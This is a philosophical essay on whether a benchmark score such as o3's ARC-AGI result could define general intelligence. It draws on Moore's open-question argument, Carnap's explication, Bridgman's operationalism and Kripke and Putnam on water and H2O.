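# Can a benchmark score define general intelligence? Moore's open-question argument and nine attempts at definition

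## What it means to define intelligence by a test score

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system with general intelligence, by which most writers mean a human range of abilities. They disagree about exactly what that requires. Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Since a benchmark yields a number, one could try to settle the dispute by defining an AGI as a system that scores high enough on the right benchmark.

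In December 2024 OpenAI's model o3 cleared such a mark, scoring 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require the solver to work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another from a few examples. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, had promised its Grand Prize for a score of 85%, but o3 could not claim it because the prize was for an efficient, open-source solution on a separate set of tasks. François Chollet, who designed the test, called the result a breakthrough in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), but denied that o3 was AGI. "Passing ARC-AGI does not equate to achieving AGI", he wrote, and o3 still failed some very easy tasks. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had doubted the link between the test and AGI since the prize began. In *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* she objected to the organisers' adding "AGI"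 to the test's name, since she did not think that solving the puzzles would necessarily lead to AGI, "whatever AGI is".

Chollet disputed what follows from the 87.5% score, not the score itself. Whether he was right to do so depends on what kind of statement connects the score with general intelligence.

### The schema and its blanks

The connecting statement has this form:

> *x* is generally intelligent if and only if *x* scores at least *t* on benchmark *B*.

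"If and only if" means that reaching *t* is enough for general intelligence and that nothing that would fall short of *t* has it. A definition needs both claims, but somebody who announces that a system is AGI needs only the first.

It is hard to fill in *B* and *t*. Mitchell was not sure why the organisers had chosen 85%, though she connected it with a figure of 84% from a study at New York University. *B* must also include more than a list of tasks. o3 scored 75.7% within the leaderboard's $10,000 limit on computing costs and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing, so whether it passes a threshold of 85% depends on the budget that *B* allows. *B* must also specify the harness, the software around a model that controls what it sees and remembers during the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists 62.7% for a newer OpenAI model under one harness and 99.9% under another.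 Finally, "scores" can refer to what a system did on one occasion (its performance) or to what it is able to do (its capability). If it refers to performance, then under the schema every human being who has never taken the test would lack general intelligence, so the schema's defenders should use it to mean capability.

In the Google DeepMind paper *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) argue for a definition of roughly this form but leave *B* and *t* unspecified. They grade systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do. Competent AGI, for example, matches at least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. They propose no benchmark and decline to fix the share of tasks a system would have to pass, though they guess that it is very high and probably below 100%, because individual people are uneven too. They want a shared, measurable definition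 so that researchers can compare models and regulators can have clear criteria. On regulation, the computer scientist Pei Wang says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that it is impossible to write a rule that fits all the definitions of AGI.

### Four readings

Even with every blank filled in, the sentence can be any of four kinds of claim, and Chollet's denial means something different for each.

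The schema may be an analytic definition, a statement of what "generally intelligent" already means. The standard example is "a bachelor is an unmarried man", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* contrasts with "That bachelor is wearing a grey suit". Anyone who understands the words can tell that the first sentence is true, but somebody has to look at the man to check the second. Philosophers call the first analytic and the second synthetic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003), competent speakers find the denial of an analytic sentence close to unintelligible, as when someone insists that some pediatricians are not doctors. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine doubted that the distinction is real, and even philosophers who accept it have found "knowledge", "cause" and "freedom" much harder to define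 than "bachelor". If the schema is analytic, though, Chollet contradicted himself, just as he would have by saying that an unmarried man was not a bachelor.

The schema may instead state a discovery, as "water is H2O" does. "Water" and "H2O" differ in meaning, and chemists had to discover that both name the same substance. Such a truth is called a synthetic identity. On this reading, general intelligence has turned out to be the property that a score of *t* on *B* picks out, whatever people had in mind when they began to use the phrase. Chollet would then have understood his own words but made a mistake of fact.

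Or the schema may be a decision about how to use a word. The simplest such decision is a stipulative definition, which doesn't have to match earlier usage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) gives the example of "raimex", an invented word for a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. Nobody can object that raimexes are really something else. Most proposals about existing words are less free. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for replacing a vague concept with a more exact one that can serve its purposes, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* offers the word "planet" as an example. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union decided that a planet is a body that orbits the Sun, has enough mass to pull itself into a nearly round shape, and has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit, a definition that excluded Pluto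 and left eight planets.

Carnap required the new concept in an explication to be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and simple. Similarity keeps the new concept on topic, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* explains, while the other three make the replacement worthwhile. Simplicity decides only between candidates that do equally well on the rest. Carnap did not require truth, so the astronomers' line could have been unhelpful but not false. Peter Strawson objected that replacing an everyday concept with a scientific one changes the subject and leaves the philosophical problem about the everyday concept unsolved. If the schema is a decision, then Chollet was either declining to adopt it or still using "AGI" in a sense that the decision had not changed.

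The remaining possibility is that the schema defines nothing and "if and only if" is too strong, because the score is only evidence of general intelligence. A thermometer reading of 37 is evidence of how warm a body is, but it is not the warmth itself. *Operationism again* points out that a tape measure round the belly can also read 37. ARC Prize treats its own tests as evidence. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and uses its benchmarks to estimate how far current systems are from that. On this reading, Chollet's denial is neither contradictory nor an unusual use of the term. He weighed one favourable piece of evidence, the score, against the easy tasks that o3 failed.

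### Where operational definitions belong

An operational definition defines a property by the procedure that measures it. The term comes from the physicist Percy Bridgman, who worked at pressures so high that all existing gauges broke down, which gave him reason to wonder what "pressure" meant when no gauge could measure it. In 1927 he wrote that "the concept is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) explains that Bridgman considered length by ruler and length by the travel time of light to be strictly two concepts, which may share a name only because the results agree where both methods apply. By the same reasoning, two benchmarks would define two kinds of general intelligence, and strictly, so would the same benchmark run with two different harnesses.

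If a concept means nothing more than the method used to measure it, there is also no point in asking whether the method is valid, because it cannot measure the wrong thing. Yet psychologists do ask whether intelligence tests have construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. Anyone who asks this already assumes that the property is something more than the score. Bridgman conceded in 1938 that his remark about synonymy went too far when people took it out of context.

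The psychologist Edward Tolman used operational definitions more modestly. In his experiments with rats, he defined hunger as the time since the last feeding, but he never denied that hunger is a feeling. A sick rat that has gone a day without food may have no appetite. That would complicate one of Tolman's experiments, but it would not show that he had misunderstood the word "hunger". The philosopher Uljana Feest, who has studied this period, interprets such definitions as partial and temporary statements of which indicators scientists will use.

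So someone who offers an "operational definition of AGI" could be making any of the four claims. In Bridgman's strong form, such a definition is a thesis about meaning and belongs with the analytic reading, while in Tolman's form it is a working decision, and the score remains evidence for something else.

### Openness and counterexamples

Two tests help show which of these claims a given schema can support. The openness test goes back to the philosopher G. E. Moore, who used it in 1903 against definitions of "good". Here, we apply it by asking whether a system that has the score is generally intelligent. The question is open if someone who understands both expressions can ask it without confusion. In the counterexample test, we ask whether something could have the score or general intelligence without the other. A program that stores all the answers might have only the score, and a clever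 person who cannot see the grids might have only the intelligence.

These tests can give different results, though they are easy to confuse because a good counterexample usually makes the question feel open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grades definitions by whether they have no actual counterexample, no possible counterexample, or the right sense. "George Washington is the first President of the United States" has no actual counterexample, though somebody else might have held the office first. "Water is H2O" has no possible counterexample either, if Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam are right that "water" names the same substance in every possible situation. Its two sides still differ in sense, and a person who speaks perfect English but knows no chemistry can wonder whether H2O is water, so the question is open even though no counterexample is possible.

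A question can also be closed when the description used does not give the word's meaning. Suppose that a certain stick in Paris fixes the length of the metre. Anyone who knows this can tell without measuring that the stick is one metre long, so the question is closed. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the stick might have been broken, and then it would have been shorter. Kripke explains such cases by saying that a description can fix what a word refers to without giving its meaning. A benchmark could in principle do this for "general intelligence". It would pick out some ability by its effects in the people who took the test and leave open what else might produce the same score.

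The tests therefore bear on the readings unequally:

| The schema as | If the question is open | If a counterexample is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Analytic definition | In trouble | Refuted |
| Synthetic identity | Unharmed | Refuted |
| Stipulation | Unharmed | Unharmed |
| Explication | Unharmed | A cost to weigh |
| Evidence | As expected | Harmed only if such cases turn up |

An open question does not conclusively refute even an analytic definition, because people overlook what their own words imply. For example, a circle is arguably by definition a closed figure of constant curvature, and many people have thought about circles without thinking of that.

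Counterexamples are a more serious problem, but how serious depends on what the schema is for. Pluto was a counterexample to the astronomers' definition by the older use of "planet", and the astronomers kept their definition anyway. Strawson's complaint becomes stronger as such exceptions accumulate, and no rule determines when an explication stops being about the old concept. Morris and colleagues likewise accept in advance that a system which passed their imagined benchmark might in theory still fail some further test. They would still count it as general "for practical purposes", because they think the remaining failures would be too unusual to matter. That is reasonable for a working definition but would be strange for a statement of meaning.

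If the score is only evidence of intelligence, the mere possibility that it could mislead hardly matters, because any instrument can go wrong. How often it misleads about the systems people actually test is what matters. Mitchell's warning in Scientific American is about this reliability. People can infer a good deal about what else someone can do from a good result on the bar exam, but she doubts they can infer the same about a machine with the same score, because it may be reproducing its training data.

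The nine cases begin outside AI, with Moore's "good" and the chemist's "water". Next come a formula for universal intelligence, IQ tests, the Turing test, benchmarks in coding and mathematics, ARC-AGI and the AGI Score of 2025. The cases end with contracts and forecasts, whose writers chose a definition for a purpose.

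## Moore on "good": the open-question argument and its critics

Moore thought that moral philosophers should ask how to define "good" before asking which things are good, because a mistake about the definition leads to more wrong moral judgements than any other. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he concluded that nobody can define it. His answer to the question of what good is was that "good is good, and that is the end of the matter".

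He admitted that this was disappointing, but he thought a lot depended on it. Vessel (2020), in *Moore’s Open Question Maneuvering*, quotes Jeremy Bentham, who held that pleasure is the only good, "or else the words good and evil have no meaning". If Moore was right, hedonists cannot defend their view this way and have to give reasons for it, as they would for any other disputed claim. In the terms of the previous section, Moore held that statements about what is good are synthetic, never analytic. He did not think this refuted Bentham's claim that pleasure is the only good, but he rejected the attempt to prove it from the meaning of a word.

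### Simple and complex notions

Moore used "horse" to distinguish three senses of "define". A speaker may announce that by "horse" he will mean a hoofed quadruped of the genus *Equus*, or he may report that most English speakers mean this by it. Moore thought "good" could be defined in both of these ways, since people have found out that it translates as *gut* in German and *bon* in French. In the third sense, a speaker defines the animal itself by describing its parts, such as its four legs, head, heart and liver, and how they are arranged. Someone who thought of all these parts in their arrangement could tell a horse from a donkey just as well as someone who thought of the whole. Moore claimed that good can't be defined in this third sense because it has no parts that we could think of in its place.

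We also explain things that the listener has never met by listing their parts. A chimaera has the head and body of a lioness, a goat's head growing from the middle of its back, and a snake for a tail. Anyone who knows lionesses, goats and snakes can work out what it would look like. Such explanations have to stop at notions that have no parts. Moore's example is yellow, which no description can explain to a person who does not already know what it is.

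A physicist might reply that yellow can be defined as the light vibrations that make a normal eye see yellow. In §10 Moore answers that we do not mean those vibrations by "yellow", since we do not perceive them. People had to notice the difference between yellow and the other colours before anyone could discover which vibrations corresponded to yellow. This seems right about the word, but it is less clear that it settles anything about the colour. The physicist could agree that nobody ever meant vibrations by "yellow" and still maintain that yellow turned out to be those vibrations. Moore did not take this possibility seriously, and much of the later criticism of his argument starts from it.

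Moore thought that good was like yellow. All good things may share some further property, just as all yellow things produce a certain kind of vibration in the light, and he thought ethics should find out what that property is. But philosophers who believed they had found it went on to say that it was goodness, a mistake Moore called the "naturalistic fallacy". When we say that an orange is yellow, we do not mean that "orange" means "yellow" or that nothing else is yellow. If the orange is also sweet, it does not follow that sweetness is yellowness. Moore thought that, in the same way, we can say that pleasure is good without meaning that pleasure is the same thing as goodness.

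The name "naturalistic fallacy" is misleading, as Moore more or less conceded. He accused people who define good by something outside nature of the same mistake, and said he did not care what it was called as long as people recognised it. He was also inconsistent about what the mistake was. Sinclair (2019), in *The Naturalistic Fallacy and the History of Metaethics*, finds at least three candidates in Moore's book: thinking that good is definable, that it is identical with some property other than good, or that it is identical with some natural or metaphysical property. A philosopher who defines the good as what we ought to desire makes the first mistake but not the third, because the definition is in moral terms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), Moore later allowed that such a definition would leave the essentials of his position intact.

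### "That which we desire to desire"

Moore's main argument comes in §13. Either good is simple, or it is complex, or the word "good" means nothing. To rule out complexity, Moore took a definition he considered one of the more plausible, that to be good is to be something we desire to desire.

The idea that "good" means "what we desire to desire" has some appeal. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting cigarettes, and her wish to be free of the craving seems a better guide to what she thinks good than the craving itself. Moore did not say who held this view. *Desiring to Desire*, by Pigden, traces it to a paper Bertrand Russell gave in 1897 to the Apostles, a secret society at Cambridge whose secrets Moore was careful to keep. Russell concluded that ethics is a branch of psychology, since what we desire to desire is a matter of psychological fact.

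Moore applies the definition to an arbitrary thing, A. Thinking that A is good would then mean thinking that A is one of the things we desire to desire, which sounds acceptable. But we can also ask, "Is it good to desire to desire A?" This question makes as much sense as "Is A good?", and we ask it to get the same sort of information. If the definition were correct, we could replace "good" with "something we desire to desire", and the question would become "Do we desire to desire to desire to desire A?" Moore thought it obvious that nobody who asks the original question has anything so complicated in mind. He added that everything we desire to desire might in fact be good. He doubted it, but he thought that merely being able to understand this doubt shows that "good" and "what we desire to desire" are two different notions.

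Later philosophers have mostly built on that last remark. They named the argument after a phrase at the end of §14, where Moore imagines an opponent who cuts off discussion by saying, "This is not an open question: the very meaning of the word decides it".

Pigden distinguishes this argument from an older one in §11, which Moore took from Henry Sidgwick. Suppose a follower of Herbert Spencer tells us to prefer the more evolved way of life because it is better. If he then says that "better" means "more evolved", he has told us only that the more evolved is more evolved, which is no reason to do anything. This is a good argument against someone who wants his moral principle both to guide action and to be true by definition. Arthur Prior, in *The Naturalistic Fallacy*, therefore credits Moore with exposing an inconsistency in some naturalists, not with disproving naturalism.

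The argument from tautology does not work against Russell. He wanted to explain why people who think a thing good usually have some motive to promote it, not to urge anybody to pursue what they desire to desire, so he could agree that his definition, once accepted, was a tautology. Pigden suspects that Moore invented the argument of §13 to deal with Russell's definition, though he calls it "a pretty big 'if'" whether Moore saw the problem. The dates only partly support Pigden. Moore wrote §13 after an 1898 draft that contained the argument from tautology, but Russell had already proposed his definition in 1897. Pigden admits this flaw and answers that Moore may have needed a while to see that the older argument could not deal with Russell.

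### From meanings to properties

Moore never numbered his premises. Pigden sets them out roughly as follows, where "X" can be any natural term, such as "pleasant", or any metaphysical one, such as "commanded by a God outside nature":

1. For every such term "X", the question "Are X things good?" is open.
2. If two expressions mean the same, every competent speaker can see this on reflection.
3. So "good" does not mean the same as any such term "X". (From 1 and 2.)
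4. The meaning of a term like "good" is the property that it stands for, so terms with different meanings stand for different properties.
5. So goodness is not identical with any natural or metaphysical property. (From 3 and 4.)

The argument moves from meanings to properties at premise 4. Up to that point, Moore has a conclusion about the word "good". That would be enough to refute Russell, who was offering a definition, but Moore wanted a conclusion about goodness itself and was content to leave words to dictionary writers.

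Sinclair explains that premise 4, which looks like an oversight today, followed from Moore's theory of meaning. Gottlob Frege had distinguished the sense of an expression from its reference, the thing it picks out. Moore rejected this distinction. For him, the meaning of "good" was the property of goodness itself, so a difference in meaning had to be a difference in property. Anyone who accepts Frege's distinction can object that two predicates with different senses may pick out the same property, as "George Washington" and "the first President of the United States" pick out the same man. According to Pigden, Bob Durrant was perhaps the first to make this objection to Moore, in 1970, and it gained force from identities that scientists had discovered, such as that of water and H2O.

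Premise 1 is also very ambitious. It covers every natural or metaphysical term, including terms nobody has thought of yet, while Moore tried only a few. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of his ethics reasonably replies on his behalf that the case gets stronger as more definitions fail the test, especially if they include the properties that matter in the leading moral theories and seem to fail for the same general reason. But however strong it gets, such a case is never the proof about all possible definitions that Moore claimed to have.

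### Does Moore assume what he wants to prove?

W. K. Frankena made the best-known early criticism in *The naturalistic fallacy* (1939). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism*, he objected to the word "fallacy" for two reasons. First, a hedonist who reasons "this is pleasant, so it is good" need not be making a logical error, because he may be assuming, without saying so, that whatever is pleasant is good. Moore could even accept that premise, as long as nobody defended it by identifying goodness with pleasantness. Second, whether anyone can define "good" in natural terms is the question in dispute, so Moore cannot settle it by calling the attempt a fallacy.

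A similar complaint applies to the open-question argument. Someone who believes that "good" means "pleasant" must also believe that "It is pleasant, but is it good?" is a closed question, even if it seems open, and would therefore see premise 1 as a mere denial of their view.

Moore's defenders usually answer by claiming only that the question seems open to competent speakers, which a hedonist can grant without giving up his definition. They then argue that the simplest explanation for why it seems open is that it is open, since we normally trust competent speakers on questions about what words mean. The argument is now an inference to the best explanation, and it no longer assumes its conclusion.

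Pigden thinks that even the original version did not beg the question, and he has a point. Any valid argument against a definition must contain a premise that the definition's defender will reject, so it is not much of an objection that a hedonist must reject premise 1. The argument begs the question only if the hedonist has no reason to accept that premise without already agreeing with Moore.

One episode suggests that people can have such a reason. In *Principia Ethica* Moore defined what we ought to do as what will produce the most good. Russell pointed out in 1904 that Moore's own argument applied to this definition, because "we ought to do what will produce the most good" does not just mean "what will produce the most good will produce the most good". Moore gave up the definition, and in *Ethics* (1912) he treated "ought" as a separate notion. The definition was his own and he had no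 prior wish to reject it, so in his case at least, the question did not seem open merely because he had already decided against the answer.

The new version is weaker, though, because an inference to the best explanation fails if someone finds a better one. Moore's critics have proposed several other reasons why the question might seem open.

### Definitions that tell us something new

Perhaps the question seems open because people who already use a word well can still learn something from a correct definition of it. Suppose a ten-year-old girl knows her first cousins as the children of her aunts and uncles. If someone tells her that a first cousin is a person who shares a grandparent with her but no parent, she may wonder whether this is true, even though she uses the word "cousin" well. She learns something when she draws a family tree and finds that it is.

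Premise 2 requires that sameness of meaning be evident to every competent speaker. If the definition taught the girl something, it therefore cannot give the meaning of "first cousin", because she would already have been able to see that it did. By the same reasoning, any analysis of any concept is either uninformative or false, a problem philosophers call the paradox of analysis. C. H. Langford put it in print in 1942, in a volume on Moore's philosophy, though Moore himself had probably discovered it. Moore made his career largely by analysing concepts, and he never found a solution. As Pigden remarks, he was relying on an assumption which, if true, "would have sabotaged his philosophical career".

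The paradox also shows that "open question" is ambiguous. Vessel finds the definitions in the literature very similar, but their differences matter here. Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons call a question open if someone could understand it completely and still not know the answer. Eric Gampel calls it open if the meanings of the words, and what follows from them, are not enough to answer it. The girl's question about cousins was open by the first definition but closed by Gampel's, although she had not noticed that it was. Moore's conclusion about meaning requires a question that is open in Gampel's sense, but his evidence, that thoughtful people can doubt the answer, shows only that it is open in Horgan and Timmons's sense.

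W. D. Ross, who shared Moore's view that good is indefinable, gave the best reply in 1930. He argued that when we accept a correct analysis, we eventually come to see it as merely spelling out what the word means. The girl with the family tree soon finds it hard to imagine someone who shares a grandparent but no parent with her and is not her cousin. But even somebody who has become certain that only pleasure is good does not come to see "pleasure is good" this way, and he still understands what someone who disputed it would be disputing.

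This reply is convincing about "pleasant". People have thought about pleasure and goodness for a very long time, and if "good" meant "pleasant", more of them should have noticed. The reply is less convincing about long, complicated definitions that no one has yet written down, because nobody has had the chance to reflect on them.

### Rules that speakers follow without knowing them

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit defend a definition of this complicated kind. They suggest that competence with a word is a disposition to use it mostly in line with certain "platitudes". The platitudes for "right" might include that people have reason to do what is right and that keeping a promise is usually right. The correct definition is then the one that best explains the platitudes. A competent speaker respects them in practice but may not recognise the theory behind them, even when shown it.

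Jackson and Pettit think that moral questions may seem open for the same reason that questions about grammar can. English speakers say "a big red ball" and not "a red big ball", though few could state the rule about the order of adjectives. If a linguist stated it for them, they could sensibly ask, "This phrase breaks your rule, but is it ungrammatical?" The question would seem open to them even if the linguist had correctly described how they had always spoken.

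Nuccetelli and Seay describe how Jackson fills this in in *Does Analytical Moral Naturalism Rest on a Mistake?* An act is right if and only if it has whatever property plays "the rightness role" in mature folk morality, meaning the ordinary moral outlook after it has had time to develop. This is supposed to follow from the concept of rightness, but people still have to find out which property plays the role. So Jackson does not claim that "right" means "pleasure-maximizing" or anything else on Moore's list, and he asks what is supposed to remain an open question. Michael Smith holds a similar view and adds that a correct analysis may need much argument before anyone accepts it.

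The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on non-naturalism offers two replies on Moore's behalf. First, if the platitudes are specific enough to single out one natural property, we can raise the open question about the platitudes themselves: "This act fits all of them, but is it right?" Second, the parallel with grammar seems to fail at an important point. If two people know English equally well and agree on how its speakers talk, they have little left to argue about when they disagree over whether a phrase is grammatical. But people who agree on every fact about how farm animals live and die can still intelligibly disagree about whether it is wrong to eat them.

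The appeal to disagreement is the stronger part, I think it is fair to say, of what Moore's defenders have here.

  

Jackson and Smith both expect moral opinion to converge eventually, which would reduce the disagreements that make ethics look unlike grammar. But nobody can yet check their prediction.

### Two recent defences

Nuccetelli and Seay try to answer Jackson and Smith directly. They ask a speaker to compare what she means by "right" with what she means by "pleasure-maximizing". She can do this without investigating anything outside her own mind, and people are normally reliable about what they themselves mean. If she judges that the two differ, she has a reason to doubt that one could replace the other without significant loss. She can then repeat the exercise with other serious candidates, such as "conducive to reproductive success" and "what we desire to desire", but she need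 not test absurd ones such as "being a cabbage".

Nuccetelli and Seay conclude that it is reasonable to believe that no purely descriptive term can replace "right", and that the burden of proof now lies with those who disagree. They do not claim to have refuted anybody. They also think they avoid the paradox of analysis, because they accept that a correct analysis need not be obvious and that a speaker may occasionally misjudge what she means. Jackson and Pettit would presumably reply that speakers go wrong precisely when they compare a word with the hidden theory behind its use. It remains disputed how much weight such judgements deserve.

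Shackel (2021), in *Constructing a Moorean ‘Open Question’ Argument*, gives up on openness altogether, since he finds the difference between open and closed questions too obscure to support the argument. He goes back to Moore's remark that "Is it good to desire to desire A?" is less complicated than "Do we desire to desire to desire to desire A?" His reconstruction goes roughly like this:

1. Both questions are intelligible, so a person who asks them has two real thoughts in mind and not just two strings of words. Shackel calls this "the real thought move".
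2. When she compares the thoughts, she notices that they differ and that one is more complex.
3. The meaning of a whole thought depends on the meanings of its parts and how they fit together, so the difference must come from a difference between "good" and "what we desire to desire".

Thomas Baldwin objected that Moore assumes people can see the structure of their own thoughts, although they are as fallible about their thoughts as about their surroundings. Shackel replies that the argument requires only that a careful person, thinking a fairly simple thought with familiar concepts, can tell that one is more complex than another. He believes Baldwin's objection would succeed only if such self-knowledge were never available.

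That seems to ask too much of the critic, who needs only to show that the comparison is unreliable in cases like this one. The girl with the cousins might well find "Is he my cousin?" a simpler thought than "Does he share a grandparent with me but no parent?" Using Shackel's method, she would conclude that the definition is wrong. Shackel could answer that she would change her mind after more reflection, but then his argument depends, as Ross's reply did, on the claim that reflection never changes anyone's mind in this way about "good".

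### "Good" as an expression of approval

The non-cognitivists agreed with Moore that the question is open but drew a different lesson. A. J. Ayer, C. L. Stevenson and R. M. Hare held, in different versions, that people who call something good are not, or not only, describing it. On Ayer's view, they are expressing approval. I can accept that a drink is pleasant, or any other fact about it, without having decided whether to approve of it.

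The non-cognitivists' explanation has an advantage over Moore's. Moore says the question stays open for every natural property anyone proposes, and he explains this by positing a simple property that no science studies. Without adding a property, the non-cognitivists can explain that no description will ever close the question because someone can accept a description without taking up an attitude. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they eventually got at least as much use out of the open-question argument as the non-naturalists did.

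Hare based his version of the open-question argument on the way "good" guides action. He thought that a person who sincerely accepts that something is good must have some commitment or motivation to pursue it where possible, and that no purely natural description can supply this. Moore did not argue this way. He remarked in *Principia Ethica* that we hardly ever think a thing good without having some attitude of will towards it, but he denied that this is always so. Late in life, in 1942, he conceded that Stevenson's view had as good a claim to be true as his own, but he soon took this back and said that he could not imagine why he had considered it.

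Even if Hare was right about motivation, non-cognitivism does not follow. A non-naturalist may hold that moral truths are unusual because they motivate those who accept them. Russell's definition was a naturalist's attempt to explain this motivation, since people who desire what they desire to desire will be moved by what they think good. J. L. Mackie, who proposed another explanation, agreed with Moore that moral words are meant to refer to non-natural properties, but thought such properties too strange to exist and concluded that the words refer to nothing.

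McPherson (2015), in *Open question argument*, reports that the most influential defences of Moore now rely on naturalists' difficulty in explaining the practical role of ethical concepts in deliberation. For example, someone deciding what to do can learn that one option would produce more pleasure and still not have decided.

### How much an open question can establish

In 1989 the philosopher David Lewis defended a successor to the definition that Moore had attacked, arguing that something is a value if we are disposed under ideal conditions to desire to desire it. Someone who was there told Pigden that Lewis introduced the paper by joking, "I am the person Moore warned you against". Lewis could revive the idea because he did not accept premise 2. He thought that an analysis could be correct without being obvious, so people's doubts about his did not refute it.

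Pigden replaces premise 2 with a weaker claim. If it is evident to some competent speakers that a thing could be X without being good, that is evidence, though not conclusive evidence, that "X" and "good" differ in meaning. This requires more than an open question, since a speaker must be able to conceive of something that is X but not good, rather than just be unsure whether X things are good. That requirement brings the argument closer to the counterexample test.

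Against Lewis, Pigden cites Martin Luther, who thought human nature so corrupt that he would have found it ridiculous to take even our idealised desires as a guide to the good. Pigden does not share this view, but he sees no contradiction in it. Lewis's answer to such cases was that they fail when we try to say exactly what bad thing ideal people would value, or what good thing they would fail to value. Pigden takes an example from science fiction, in which aliens might see human beings as a plague that spreads through the galaxy and ruins every planet it reaches. Human extinction could conceivably be good for the universe as a whole, yet even ideal human beings would presumably still want the species to survive.

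Whether this persuades readers depends on how well they think they can conceive of the case, and Lewis could still say that the intuition reflects superficial thinking. Pigden accepts that his argument works only against one definition at a time and never conclusively. Moore also came to think he had claimed too much. Sinclair quotes him later calling what he had said on the subject "a mass of confusions", though Moore still believed that its core was "true and important".

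The core of Moore's argument is worth keeping as evidence about meaning. It is strong evidence against any short definition whose correctness ought to be obvious, such as "good" as "pleasant", because competent people have considered that definition for centuries and can still deny it without confusion. It is weaker evidence against Lewis's definition, and very weak evidence against one like Jackson's, whose details nobody has yet worked out.

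Without premise 4, the open-question argument proves nothing about the properties themselves. Even if everyone agreed, after full reflection, that "good" and "pleasant" differ in meaning, goodness and pleasantness might still be a single property that we think of in two ways. To exclude this, a non-naturalist needs a further argument that goodness is not the kind of thing whose nature people could discover as chemists discovered the nature of water. Horgan and Timmons tried to show this with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth.

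## Water and temperature: identities that were discovered

Horgan and Timmons modelled Moral Twin Earth on an older thought experiment about water. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"*, Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, very much like ours except that its lakes and seas contain a liquid with a long chemical formula, abbreviated XYZ. XYZ tastes like water and quenches thirst, and the people of Twin Earth, who speak English, call it "water". Visitors from Earth would also think it was water until they analysed it.

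Putnam then moves the story back to 1750, when nobody on either planet knew the chemistry. Oscar, a typical speaker on Earth, and his double on Twin Earth might have shared every belief and feeling about what they drank, but Putnam argues that they were talking about different liquids. Oscar used "water" for whatever was the same liquid as the stuff around him, and that was H2O, although he had no way to find out. If someone had handed him a glass of XYZ, he would have called it water and been wrong.

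If Putnam is right, people can use "water" competently without knowing what makes two samples the same liquid. This explains how "Is H2O water?" can be an open question even though the answer is yes, and why Moore's inference from different meanings to different properties fails here.

### Why the identity is necessary if it is true

Chemists discovered that water is H2O, so it is natural to think that water could have been something else. Saul Kripke argued in *Naming and Necessity* that it could not. His argument runs roughly as follows:

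1. A "rigid designator" is an expression that picks out the same thing in every possible situation where that thing exists. "Nixon" is one. "The US President in 1970" is not, because Hubert Humphrey might have won the election.
2. "Water" is rigid. If the lakes had been full of some other liquid that looked and tasted the same, they would have been full of "fool's water", just as iron pyrites is fool's gold.
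3. "H2O" is rigid too.
4. Water is in fact H2O.
5. So "water" and "H2O" pick out the same substance in every possible situation, and there is no situation in which water is anything else.

Only step 4 comes from chemistry, but the conclusion does not follow without it. The conclusion could not have been false, yet nobody could have known it without investigation. Most philosophers had assumed there were no such truths, because they treated "necessary" and "knowable without investigation" as the same thing.

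Step 2 is the most open to dispute, because Kripke supports it by asking how we would describe imagined cases, and some people describe them differently. They accept that besides "our heat" there might have been another form of heat, one not found in the actual world. Kripke was inclined to disagree, but he thought the difference mattered little, since they could substitute "our heat" wherever he had written "heat".

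Kripke and Putnam both answer a more obvious objection, that water might have turned out not to be H2O. Kripke says this is a loose way of saying something true. People could have had all the evidence that chemists had in 1750 while looking at a liquid that was not H2O, but that liquid would not have been water. Putnam accepts that we can imagine experiences that would convince us that water is not H2O, but he concludes that "conceivability is no proof of logical possibility".

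### The argument from divergence

Suppose someone claims that general intelligence and the ability to score *t* on benchmark *B* are one property, as water and H2O are one substance. If Kripke is right, this is true only if no possible system could have one without the other. A single possible exception would refute the claim, even if the two were perfectly correlated in actual systems. In a stock example, every animal with a heart also has kidneys, but having a heart is not the same property as having kidneys, because there could have been an animal with only one of them.

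The difficulty is telling a possible case from one that only seems possible. In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke thinks that heat is molecular motion, yet it seems that molecules could move without any heat. He explains that we are really imagining molecules moving without anybody *feeling* them as heat. He also discusses the theory that pain is the firing of certain nerve fibres, called C-fibres. It seems that these fibres could fire without any pain, but he doubts that the same explanation works here, because a pain that nobody feels as pain is not a pain.

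A defender of the score could try Kripke's explanation too, and say that someone who imagines a high-scoring system without intelligence may only be imagining an intelligent system that doesn't seem intelligent to us. This reply is fair if the example describes only how the system seems to an observer. It is much less convincing if the example includes how the system gets its answers, for instance that somebody stored them in it beforehand.

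### Picking out a property without defining it

The defender could also fall back on the weaker claim that we use the score only to identify which property "general intelligence" refers to. On Kripke's account, we use the stick in Paris only to identify which length "metre" refers to, which is why the stick itself might have been longer or shorter than a metre.

Kripke thinks that words for natural phenomena often get their reference in a similar way. We identify light as whatever affects our eyes in a certain way, but there would still have been light if everyone had been blind. He treats "yellow" the same way. We pick out the property by how yellow things look, and physicists may then find out what it is. Moore overlooked this possibility when he told his physicist that nobody means light vibrations by "yellow".

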